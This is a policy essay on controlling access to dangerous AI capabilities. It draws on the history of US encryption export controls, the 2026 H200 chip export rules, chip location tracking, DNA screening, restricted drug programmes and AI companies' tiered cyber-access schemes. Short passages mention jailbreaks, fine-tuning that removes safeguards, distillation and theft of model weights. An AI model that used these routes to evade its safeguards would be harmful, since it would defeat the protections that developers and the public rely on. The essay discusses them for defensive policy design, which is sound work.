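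MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training needed to reach a given score is falling, using models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a score with less training than any before them. The typical decline was 16-fold a year, or 60-fold with some score levels weighted more heavily. Both figures are far above the threefold estimate behind MIRI's treaty proposal. That estimate came from older models and left out the later stages of training.

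Small groups may not get the full benefit of these improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as computing power grows. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it made training 6 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. The experiments stopped far short of frontier scale, so the paper's estimates of larger gains are extrapolations.

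To see what this uncertainty means for policy, suppose a dangerous capability first takes $1 billion of computing to train, and officials worry about groups with $1 million to spend. Ignoring cheaper chips, those groups could afford it in less than two years if the cost falls 50-fold a year, in three years if it falls 10-fold a year, and in ten years if it halves each year.

Attackers may not have to wait even that long, because wealthy developers publish models that small groups could never have trained. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), these models are only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Officials estimating how long they can deny access should therefore watch what well-funded developers plan to release, as well as what a small group could build.

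### How the United States lost control of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armies were nearly the only customers for good encryption, so denying it to everyone else did little harm. The United States treated it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that an exporter needed a licence naming the product and the final customer, and that getting one could take months. Diffie and Landau both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and favoured looser rules, but much of their account agrees with the official studies.

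In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, for its own sensitive but unclassified information. Around the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal limits on research and publication, but an expert committee later recommended only that researchers submit their papers voluntarily. The government could still restrict exports, and export controls became its main tool.

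According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose their ability to listen in.

The NSA also had reason to worry about weak encryption if enough people used it. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. It can select encrypted messages when few people encrypt, but when many do, there are too many to store. The agency's losses therefore came partly from ordinary businesses and individuals protecting their own messages, and vetting users could not prevent that harm without also giving up the benefits.

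In 1992, the US government and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find as a 40-bit one. The National Research Council could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. A personal computer could already find a 40-bit key in about a month.

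The limit also weakened security inside the United States, although people there could legally use any encryption. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with strong encryption in shops, but most people downloaded the weaker version, which foreigners could also get.

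Around the time of the RSA deal, a programmer named Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. In 1994, officials let a textbook containing complete encryption programs leave the country but required a licence for a disk with the same programs on it.

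**Clipper and key escrow.** In 1993, the government tried a form of managed access called key escrow. It proposed to replace DES with Clipper, which had much stronger 80-bit keys, and to have federal agencies hold a copy of each key, split into two parts. Anyone could use strong encryption, provided the government could read their messages when it needed to.

Clipper became an official standard, but few people bought it. Many customers wanted encryption to keep their messages private from governments too, and foreign companies had little reason to trust American agencies with their keys. In the break-even test, s was close to zero for these customers. Escrow was also unlikely to stop a determined criminal, who could use PGP instead. A condition on access works badly if it removes the reason for wanting the technology and the people it targets can easily avoid the condition.

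At Congress's request, the National Research Council set up a panel of 16 experts, 13 of whom received security clearances. So many had worked in government that opponents of encryption controls expected the panel to support the controls, but it concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". It also recommended that companies be able to export DES easily.

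The panel thought the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies had built encryption into ordinary office software. But major powers made their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that the United States could not break in practice, so the controls worked best against the people the NSA had the least reason to watch.

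**The 1996 executive order.** In November, Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) and a memorandum issued the same day moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department. The memorandum provided for returning products to the Munitions List if a new law left Commerce without adequate controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect six weeks later. Diffie and Landau say exporters doubted that much would change, because the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work.

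The government also kept trying to get access to keys, though it now called this "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad reputation. For two years, companies could export DES products if they promised to develop a key-recovery system. For stronger products, they needed to have the system before they could export. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* reports only one company known to have approval for a product as strong as 256 bits, and that company was a client of the law firm that wrote the paper.

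In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, unveiled a machine it had built for less than $250,000 that could break DES by trying one key after another. The machine found the right key in 56 hours. A foreign intelligence service could afford one too. Two months later, the administration relaxed the rules on exporting 56-bit products and retreated from key recovery. By then, customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

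Daniel Bernstein, a former graduate student at Berkeley, argued in court that the First Amendment gave him the right to publish encryption code online without a licence. A federal district court agreed, and so did an appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but new export rules came out first and the rehearing never took place. The government thus avoided a Supreme Court ruling that might have ended its control over published code.

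By September 1999, a bill to loosen controls on encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration announced that it would make similar changes itself, which allowed it to keep its legal powers. Under the rules it issued in January 2000, key length largely stopped determining what companies could export. Exporters could sell encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

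Widely sold "retail" products faced few limits after a single review, and people who published open-source code only had to notify the government. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment to protect national communications networks. Under this form of managed access, ordinary users could have strong encryption, and the conditions were aimed at the NSA's main targets. In July, after the European Union ended controls among its members and close partners, the United States dropped its licence requirement for the same countries.

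### The cost that came later

The 40-bit deal had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that programs used to exchange secret keys. Web servers and browsers supported these weak "export-grade" keys so they could communicate with exported products, and many still did long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this support. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick the browser and server into using a 512-bit key, even though both could handle much stronger ones, and then break it.

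Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by public safety organisations worldwide. These problems affected people who had nothing to do with the original dispute, more than a decade after it ended. None would have appeared in a yearly estimate of B or C in the 1990s. A developer that weakens a product to satisfy a temporary rule should therefore plan how to remove the weakness when the rule ends.

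### Which warning signs were visible, and when

| Sign that denial was failing | When it was visible | Government policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Academics were publishing strong methods | Late 1970s | Voluntary review of papers, plus export controls |
| A free program exceeded the export limit | Early 1990s | A criminal investigation, and a limit of 40 bits for ordinary software |
| Amateurs could break the permitted keys | Summer 1995 | An offer to allow 64 bits if approved parties held copies of the keys |
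| American companies were turning to foreign partners | 1996 and 1997 | 56-bit exports in return for work on key recovery |

The amateur attacks should have been the clearest warning that exportable products no longer kept a company's secrets safe. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

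Foreign supply was harder to judge. Critics often cited a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems, which had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. But the National Research Council found elementary mistakes in brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, such as allowing a key of a single character. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. Both sides could find support in these facts, because motivated people could get strong encryption, while most businesses were still waiting for a reputable supplier to build it into the software they already used.

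Companies also found legal ways around the rules. In early 1996, RSA announced a partnership with the Chinese government to develop encryption software in China. In late 1997, RSA acquired a Japanese company to form a subsidiary outside the American rules, and Sun announced that it would sell a 128-bit product from a Moscow firm, according to Computerwoche.

By the summer of 1996, the government had the National Research Council's report, as well as evidence that the permitted keys were too weak and that its most important targets did not need American products. A reasonable official could have made the switch then, about three and a half years before the new rules took effect. Waiting was less dangerous than it might be with another technology, since encryption mostly protects people. With a tool for designing pathogens, switching too early could be a worse mistake than switching too late.

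Officials were still slow to revise their view of the controls. In a 2000 report, the Commerce Department wrote that only a "small" number of countries could produce highly sophisticated encryption, and that the controls could be very effective. A year later, it called the number "growing" but kept its conclusion. In the 2000 report, the department had also stated that the controls achieved their purpose of restricting the export of commercial encryption. That definition of success may partly explain why the conclusion did not change, since the controls could meet it even if every foreign intelligence target got strong encryption elsewhere.

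## Choosing what to control: chips, model weights or hosted use

American officials controlled encryption by licensing exported products, which affected ordinary customers far more than foreign governments that wrote their own ciphers. Anyone who wants to restrict dangerous uses of AI has more places to intervene. An attacker needs either a model's weights or an account with someone who has them, and whoever runs the model needs chips. An attacker who wants a biological weapon also needs materials that no model can supply.

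| Control point | What the controller can see | What it can refuse | What it can take back | Common ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, shipments, large data centres | A sale or export | Very little after delivery | Smuggling, front companies, renting chips abroad |
| Cloud computing | The customer and the amount of computing, but often not its purpose | A contract or a large job | Future computing time | Shell companies, spreading work across providers |
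| Model weights | Who holds the copies, until one gets out | A download or transfer | Nothing, once an outsider has a copy | Theft, leaks, another developer's open-weight model |
| Hosted access | Accounts, requests and answers | A user or a request | An account, or the whole model | False identities, stolen accounts, jailbreaks |
| A single capability | Requests for that kind of help | That kind of help, for some users or all | The capability | Disguised requests, jailbreaks, a different model |
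| DNA synthesis | The customer and the sequence ordered | An order | Future orders, but not delivered DNA | Suppliers that do not screen, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory |

Controls on chips and cloud computing affect almost everything people do with AI, because the same processor can run a hospital's model or an army's. Controls at the last three points in the table interfere with fewer legitimate users, but each works only if the attacker has to use a supplier that applies it.

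### Hosted access and single capabilities

Because a hosted model runs on the operator's computers, the operator can inspect each answer before sending it and close the accounts of users who break the rules. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models after a government order in June 2026. The developer cannot do any of this when people download a model and run it on their own machines.

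Kembery and colleagues suggest that developers who host their models offer fine-tuning as well as chat. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can inspect the examples beforehand and delete the altered model afterwards. Fine-tuning also gives attackers another way to weaken safeguards, so they want developers to test for dangerous abilities and jailbreaks separately under each kind of access. They warn that an attacker might use an older, unprotected model to break into a newer one.

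Hosting a model protects its weights better than its abilities. A customer can copy many of those abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. The operator can limit how many answers each account gets, but an operator with millions of customers will find it hard to stop people from pooling the answers they collect.

The narrowest control within a model is to withhold one capability, such as writing a program that exploits a software flaw, and leave everything else available. This works best when few legitimate users need the capability and the developer can separate it from the rest. Making a virus more contagious probably meets both conditions better than finding software flaws, a capability programmers need every day.

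### Why weights need such strong protection

Some people deliberately remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken them by accident while fine-tuning. Licence terms don't do much to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

A thief who steals the weights of a hosted model gets everything a download would have provided. Discovering the theft afterwards does not undo it, so weight security has to stop a copy from getting out. It must cover every place the developer keeps the weights, including rented data centres, and prevent any employee from copying them alone.

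Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large. At a gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the same copy takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. A server that sends only text can still work under such a limit. The limit is less effective if the thief can compress the weights or take over many servers at once.

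How long this protection matters depends on what other developers publish. Open-weight models soon match new cyber abilities, so stealing the weights gives criminals a head start of only months. If no one publishes a model with the same biological abilities, the weights may need protection for years.

### US chip exports from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. As with the 40-bit limit on encryption, companies designed products to fit the rule. Nvidia made slower chips that fell below the threshold. After BIS tightened it in 2023, Nvidia introduced a still weaker chip, the H20.

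Chips could also reach China through other countries. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule also covered some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

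The new administration had meanwhile stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. In December President Trump offered to allow sales of the H200 in return for 25%. By the government's measure of processing performance, an H200 is more than six times as powerful as an H20.

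### The H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse H200 licences with a review of each application, which moved the chip from prevention to managed access. The main conditions were:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
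- Exports could not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, to stop prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.
- The exporter had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment.

The laboratory test may also have solved a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, and the government can then charge a 25% import tariff. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this arrangement.

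In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US military lists as Chinese military companies.

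EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records date from May and mark the chips "Approved, not shipped". Some approvals also look too large for the volume limit. EconoTimes lists 300,000 AMD chips, but CNAS estimated that AMD's worldwide sales of its eligible chip, the MI325X, were equivalent to only about 97,000 H200s. Most of those 300,000 chips could not have shipped under the limit unless the licences covered other AMD models or American sales rose sharply.

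The Chinese government restricted the trade too. CNAS reports that customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter, while technology companies were told to buy them only when necessary. In July a US official told Congress that a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August.

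Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in a single quarter. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. The US could still license such sales in late 2026, but Nvidia's forecast included none.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

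Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of hosted software that foreign users could not download.

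The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. Centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

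The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments. But a data centre can cut off a customer who rents chips, whereas Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold to a customer in Shanghai. This makes rental from a trustworthy operator a better form of managed access than a sale. Rental still isn't fully reversible, since a customer who trains a model on rented chips can keep the weights.

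### Arguments for and against selling the chips

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for the H200 rule, argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January announcement that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Nvidia said the sales would help it compete abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. A ban gives Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers, and every American sale takes some business from those chipmakers. But the Chinese government was already discouraging purchases to protect them, so American permission could have only a limited effect.

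CNAS opposes the sales because of their scale. It estimated that the 50% limit would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026 and enough to train models as good as the best American ones. CNAS concedes that the United States would still widen its lead if its computing power kept tripling each year and sales to China stayed fixed. But it doubts that sales would stay fixed, because chipmakers would press to sell the next generation of chips too.

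The second objection is that the conditions are almost impossible to enforce. A company in China can pass chips to another company or rent them to the army, and Chinese law requires firms to assist the security services. Yet the rule relies on these firms to screen their customers and report them to Washington. CNAS also cites a finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, so a blacklist of military companies will miss many of them.

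The review of applications also depends on the reviewers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressured staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other agencies sometimes objected.

Supporters of sales can answer that Chinese buyers get around a ban anyway. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If the charge is accurate, this one scheme was worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales in its best-documented quarter. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell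 chips, which are more advanced than the H200 and remain banned. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of selling Chinese customers remote access.

These cases show that some chips got past the ban, but not that the ban was useless. Smugglers charge more, cannot offer normal technical support and may lose a shipment. CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies called the shortage of chips their main bottleneck. Smuggling also weakens the case for conditional sales, because a buyer who can hide banned chips can also hide a breach of licence conditions. The evidence supports better enforcement more clearly than a complete ban or open sales.

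### Checking where a chip is

Hendrycks and colleagues favour a timed location check to improve enforcement. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

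The smuggler could instead leave the chip disconnected, though that would at least give inspectors a place to start looking. A more skilled smuggler might extract the secret code that identifies the chip and use it to answer from a decoy near the server. Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to use a method of detecting diverted chips. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed timed signals, inspections or certification by an American company that kept control of the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says its staff told him privately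 that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

By July, Senate leaders planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November. Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so a dishonest owner could move chips before inspectors arrived. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

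If tracking works, it could replace some broader controls. Supporters say it would let companies sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without worrying that the chips would end up in China. The November rule instead requires licences for most advanced chips going to those countries, even when the buyer is honest.

### DNA synthesis and other outside bottlenecks

A control outside the model can catch an attacker whichever model they used to plan the attack, including one they downloaded. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and ask the customer to justify a match. This screening does not affect most AI users.

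The smallpox regime already depends partly on such checks. In 2017 the public learned that Canadian scientists had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Guarding the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus would not stop a skilled group from trying to rebuild it the same way, but a DNA company could refuse the order.

An attacker can get around screening by finding a supplier that doesn't check orders. Some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the makers of those machines need to build in checks too. AI design tools may also produce harmful proteins whose genes don't resemble the ones screening software checks for. An attacker who grows a natural bacterium such as anthrax doesn't need to order its DNA, so rules on access to stocks still matter.

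Computer attacks have no equally good bottleneck outside the model. An attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and nobody can screen everyone who buys those. Governments and companies can protect the targets, but to restrict the attacker they mostly have to control the model.

### Matching the control to the danger

The best control point is usually the narrowest one that still catches the harmful use and that the controller can reverse. To find it:

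1. Describe the harmful act, who would attempt it, and everything that person would need.
2. Cross out any need that the attacker could easily meet from an uncontrolled source.
3. Among the remaining points, choose the one that blocks the fewest legitimate users.
4. Check that the controller can withdraw access if the danger turns out to be worse than expected, and restore it if the control was a mistake.
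5. If no single point is reliable enough, add another that would not fail for the same reason, or move to a broader one.

When the threat is a novice who wants to make a virus, these steps lead first to DNA screening and to withholding a few biological capabilities from the public. A jailbreak would not defeat the DNA screening, so the two controls back each other up. If a model could make such an attack much easier, its developer should also withhold the weights.

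Hospitals need the same AI capability to defend their computer systems that a criminal would use to break into them, so the narrowest useful point of control is the user's account on a hosted model. If an open-weight model can do the job just as well, step 2 rules out account controls too, and restricting hosted models will do little except slow down defenders.

Controls on accounts and single capabilities do not stop a rival state from training its own frontier model. The narrowest controls that could still do so are on chips and large-scale cloud computing, even though they affect many harmless users. Cloud access is easier to withdraw than chips that have been sold, so a government that decides to allow some access should generally prefer renting out chips to selling them, provided it trusts the operator and can accept that the customer will keep whatever it trains.

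## Deciding who gets access and on what terms

Controls on user accounts help only if the operator can tell a hospital's security staff from a criminal. Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. Thalidomide and isotretinoin both cause birth defects. American patients eventually got both drugs under very similar rules, but women taking thalidomide had far fewer pregnancies than women taking isotretinoin.

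### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1956 as a sedative, and another 46 countries licensed it. In late 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, suggested that it was causing severe limb defects in newborns. Germany and several other countries soon withdrew it, but it had already harmed about 10,000 children, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. In 1965 a third doctor, Sheskin, reported that the drug worked against an inflammatory complication of leprosy.

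The FDA, which had kept thalidomide off the American market in the 1960s, approved it for that complication in 1998. The manufacturer, Celgene, had to run a restricted programme called S.T.E.P.S. (System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety), which worked like this:

1. The doctor, the pharmacist and the patient each registered.
2. The patient received counselling about birth defects and agreed to the conditions.
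3. A sexually active woman who could become pregnant used two methods of birth control, from a month before treatment until a month after it.
4. She took a pregnancy test in the 24 hours before starting, and more tests during treatment.
5. Patients received a limited supply and had to come back for more. An Indian clinic that followed the same protocol gave out four weeks' worth at a time and told patients not to share it, as *Thalidomide in the treatment of erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL)* describes.
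6. Patients answered surveys about whether they were following the rules.

About 124,000 patients registered between September 1998 and the end of 2004, according to *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006). About 6,000 of them were women who could become pregnant. One became pregnant during treatment, after an initial negative test, and miscarried. Two others were already pregnant when they received the drug.

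The Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program* describes two patient surveys, neither of which recorded any pregnancies. The first was compulsory and enrolled 26,655 patients. Its staff contacted patients or their doctors when the answers revealed serious lapses, so the survey also helped enforce the rules. The second was voluntary, and only about 47% of the patients contacted took part, which may be why it missed the few pregnancies that occurred.

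Thalidomide did more damage in Brazil. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports 33 cases of thalidomide birth defects between 1969 and 1995 and three more in 2005 and 2006. In two of the three later cases, the woman had taken thalidomide prescribed to someone else. Vetting patients doesn't protect people who take the drug without applying for it, although keeping the supply small leaves less to share.

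### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, treats severe acne. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) recounts how American regulators and manufacturers tightened the rules on the drug three times.

| Period | Main rules for women | Who could block a prescription | Recorded pregnancies |
|---|---|---|---|
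| 1982–1987 | Warnings on the label and in a brochure | Nobody, beyond the doctor's own judgement | Repeated reports of birth defects |
| 1988–2001 | Consent form, pregnancy test, two methods of birth control | Still nobody | 3.4 per 1,000 courses, later 2.8 |
| 2002–2005 | Two tests, and a yellow sticker from the doctor on each prescription | The pharmacist, if there was no sticker | Little change |
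| From 2006 (iPLEDGE) | Monthly tests, which the doctor records in a central database | The pharmacist, unless the database shows that doctor and patient have complied | 3 to 5 per 1,000 a year, after a worse first year |

The iPLEDGE figures come from *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, which reports more than 4,600 pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. Among women who could become pregnant, the pregnancy rate with thalidomide was at most 0.5 per 1,000.

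Part of the difference comes from the patients. From mid-2001, more than 88% of thalidomide use was for cancer, and seriously ill women are probably less likely to conceive. Isotretinoin patients are mostly healthy, and many are teenagers who may not want to discuss sex with a dermatologist. Doctors also wrote far more prescriptions for isotretinoin, over 1.4 million a year, about half of them for women and girls.

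The main problem was that people skipped required precautions, not that they were unaware of the risk. In the programme that began in 1988, 99% of women in one study remembered being told to avoid pregnancy, but 36% did not get the required pregnancy test before starting treatment. Under the sticker system, 34% of women at risk of pregnancy missed at least one of the two required tests, and 54% of those who were sexually active did not use two methods of birth control. Doctors promised to give stickers only to women who qualified, but nobody checked whether they did so.

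The iPLEDGE database finally let pharmacists enforce the testing rule. But the dermatologist Steven Feldman points out in the same article that testing detects pregnancies and does not prevent them. Under the sticker system, better testing at the start could have caught only the estimated 13% of affected pregnancies that began before treatment. Another 32% began after treatment, when patients had little contact with the programme. Preventing the rest depended mostly on couples using contraception or abstaining from sex.

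Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE helped. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* finds no significant improvement over the sticker system, while *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* says there was a significant improvement, citing a study of Kaiser Permanente patients in California. That study found 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses under the two systems combined, or 2.9 per 1,000, about the same as in the 1990s. Canada's voluntary programme had 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. Researchers counted pregnancies differently in each place, but these figures give little reason to think the strictest rules made a large difference.

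A gatekeeper can check a fact on the day, such as a negative test, much more easily than control what somebody does over the following month. An AI company that verifies a user's passport has the same difficulty controlling what that user does afterwards.

### What to check, and how often

**Identity or purpose.** Identity checks are cheap, and software can do most of the work. They also make bans easier to enforce, because a person with one passport cannot easily reapply under another name. But they reveal little about intentions, and a criminal with a clean record will pass. A purpose check requires evidence of the work itself, such as a contract to test a particular hospital's network. This is more informative, but it takes skilled reviewers and relies more on their judgement.

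Access can be granted to individuals or to organisations. An organisation can supervise its staff, and it has a business to lose if they break the rules. But a single approval may cover thousands of employees, some of whom may be careless or dishonest. The anthrax rules address this by requiring both the laboratory and its staff to be vetted. OpenAI has a weaker version of this arrangement, in which it approves a company and the company's administrators choose which employees or projects get the extra capabilities.

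Access can depend on a single check or on regular renewal. An approval becomes less reliable over time because people change jobs and thieves steal accounts. The drug programmes renew approvals every month, which places some burden on honest patients. Under iPLEDGE, a woman and her doctor must both enter their confirmations within the same seven-day window, as *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* explains. The operator of a hosted model can renew approvals less often because it can see how each customer uses the model between renewals.

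With separate tiers of access, the operator can vet someone who wants to understand a virus warning less strictly than someone who wants to break into a bank's network with the bank's permission.

**Liability for breach.** Applicants can sign a legal statement that they will work only on systems they have permission to test. An established security firm that breaks this promise could lose its access and customers and be held liable in court. A criminal using a stolen identity has little to fear from these consequences, so liability mainly encourages honest customers to be careful. A written requirement also achieves little if nobody can turn away the people who ignore it, as isotretinoin's early programmes showed.

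### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic first made Claude Mythos Preview available to a short list of organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

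The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had to meet security requirements first. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Later that month, the US government cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions to use the newer Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

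On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply. The program has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. All three tiers include the Mythos 5.1 model but differ in the work Anthropic allows. The top tier, to which Glasswing's members moved, includes work on power grids, banks and flight-control systems (Antipov, 2026, *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude*). Users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters (LeMagIT, 2026, *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program*).

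### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI first based access on identity, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automatic identity verification for individuals. In April it began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic's comparable model was available to a few dozen organisations. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues for objective criteria on the grounds that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

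In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of late November.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not needed | Adults, companies and governments | Companies only |
| Intended work | Writing, reviewing and repairing code | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Authorised attacks and advanced research on flaws |
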